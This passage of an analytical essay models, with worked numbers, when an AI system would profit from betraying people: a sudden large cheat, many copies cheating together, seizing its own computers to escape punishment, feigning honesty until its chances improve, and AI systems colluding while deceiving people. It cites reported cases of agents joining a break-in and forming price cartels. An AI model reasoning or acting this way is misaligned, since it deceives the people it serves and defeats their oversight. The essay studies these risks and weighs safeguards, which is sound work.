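Both models describe gradual change over many generations. An AI could also stay honest for years and then cheat once, on a large scale. Suppose trade with people is worth 10 a year to it. At 10 per cent interest, all future trade is worth 100 today, and the AI would lose that if people discovered the betrayal.

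A betrayal that gains 50 therefore isn't worthwhile if people would discover it at least half the time. One that gains 200 is worthwhile even if discovery is certain, because the AI has only 100 to lose. If the trade shrinks by 10 per cent a year, as it might if Hendrycks is right about its declining value, future trade is worth only 50, so even certain discovery would just cancel out a gain of 50. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon would also have less to lose, like a player in the last round of a repeated game.

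AI may make large gains easier to reach because many copies can act together. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report of running roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem. They also note that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test joined the break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose one copy could gain 0.2 by cheating, but if people found out they would stop trusting every copy, a loss worth 100. Any detection rate above one in 500 makes this unprofitable. If 1,000 copies cheat together, they gain 200, but the loss of trust is still worth only 100. Acting together probably makes discovery more likely, and Hugging Face did detect the break-in, but in this example the copies would gain more than they lost even if discovery were certain.

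A betrayal could also leave people unable to punish the AI, for example if the AI gained control of the computers it runs on. Suppose a successful betrayal gains the AI 200 with no punishment, while a failed one gains nothing and loses it 100 in future trade. Betrayal is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above one in three, or above one in eleven if success brings 1,000. An AI whose chances were improving would do best to behave well and wait, so a long honest record would be no evidence against a later betrayal. Hendrycks compares this to a prisoner who cooperates until his release.

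This reasoning applies only to a system that plans ahead. Selection favours behaviour that has already succeeded, and a betrayal that can happen only once has no earlier successes. Boudry and Friederich therefore treat sudden catastrophes as a separate problem from natural selection. Still, success with smaller cheats could leave a system inclined to try a larger one.

### What could keep the gain small

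The simplest protection is to limit what any one system controls. If an AI can take at most 40 units of other people's money, a detection rate of 40 per cent makes betrayal unprofitable. Schelling's advice to split a large exchange into small ones works the same way. The limit fails if several systems, each with access to 40 units, cheat together.

Taking back what the AI has gained also helps, but only if people still have the power to do so. If the AI loses both the 200 and its future trade when it is caught, betrayal stops paying once people catch it two times in three.

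Rival AI systems could supply some of that power. Hendrycks suggests that cooperative systems could band together against any that tried to seize control, much as small human groups have resisted would-be tyrants. He notes that this works only if no single system is stronger than all the others combined, and that the alliance might turn against people.

An AI system's rivals can also be its trading partners. Suppose its trade with other AI systems is worth 90 a year, on top of the 10 from people. If every partner would abandon it after discovering a betrayal, it stands to lose future trade worth 1,000 instead of 100. Betraying people for a gain of 200 is then unprofitable if the chance of discovery is at least one in five.

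### Honest with one another, but not with people

AI partners would have a reason to leave a system that deceives people only if its treatment of people indicated how it would treat other AIs, which it might not. Two programs that can read each other's code, like the FairBots, can establish trust through proofs about that code, without looking at how either one treats people. People cannot offer or check such proofs. An AI could then deceive people and keep its AI partners, so it would again have only 100 to lose.

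Hendrycks thinks similarity would widen this gap. In biology, selection can favour helping close relatives because they carry many of the same genes. AI systems resemble one another far more than they resemble people, so he expects any such favouritism among AI systems to exclude people.

The price cartels in the vending-machine contests are a mild example of AI systems cooperating at people's expense. But the sellers also broke agreements with one another, so we can't assume AI systems will be honest with each other any more than with people. Honesty among them probably needs the same support from records, penalties or readable code.

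People could try to link the two kinds of trust by giving AI buyers access to human customers' complaints. That would help only if the buyers used the complaints, and the AI customers in Erlei and Meub's simulated market mostly ignored even their own bad experiences.
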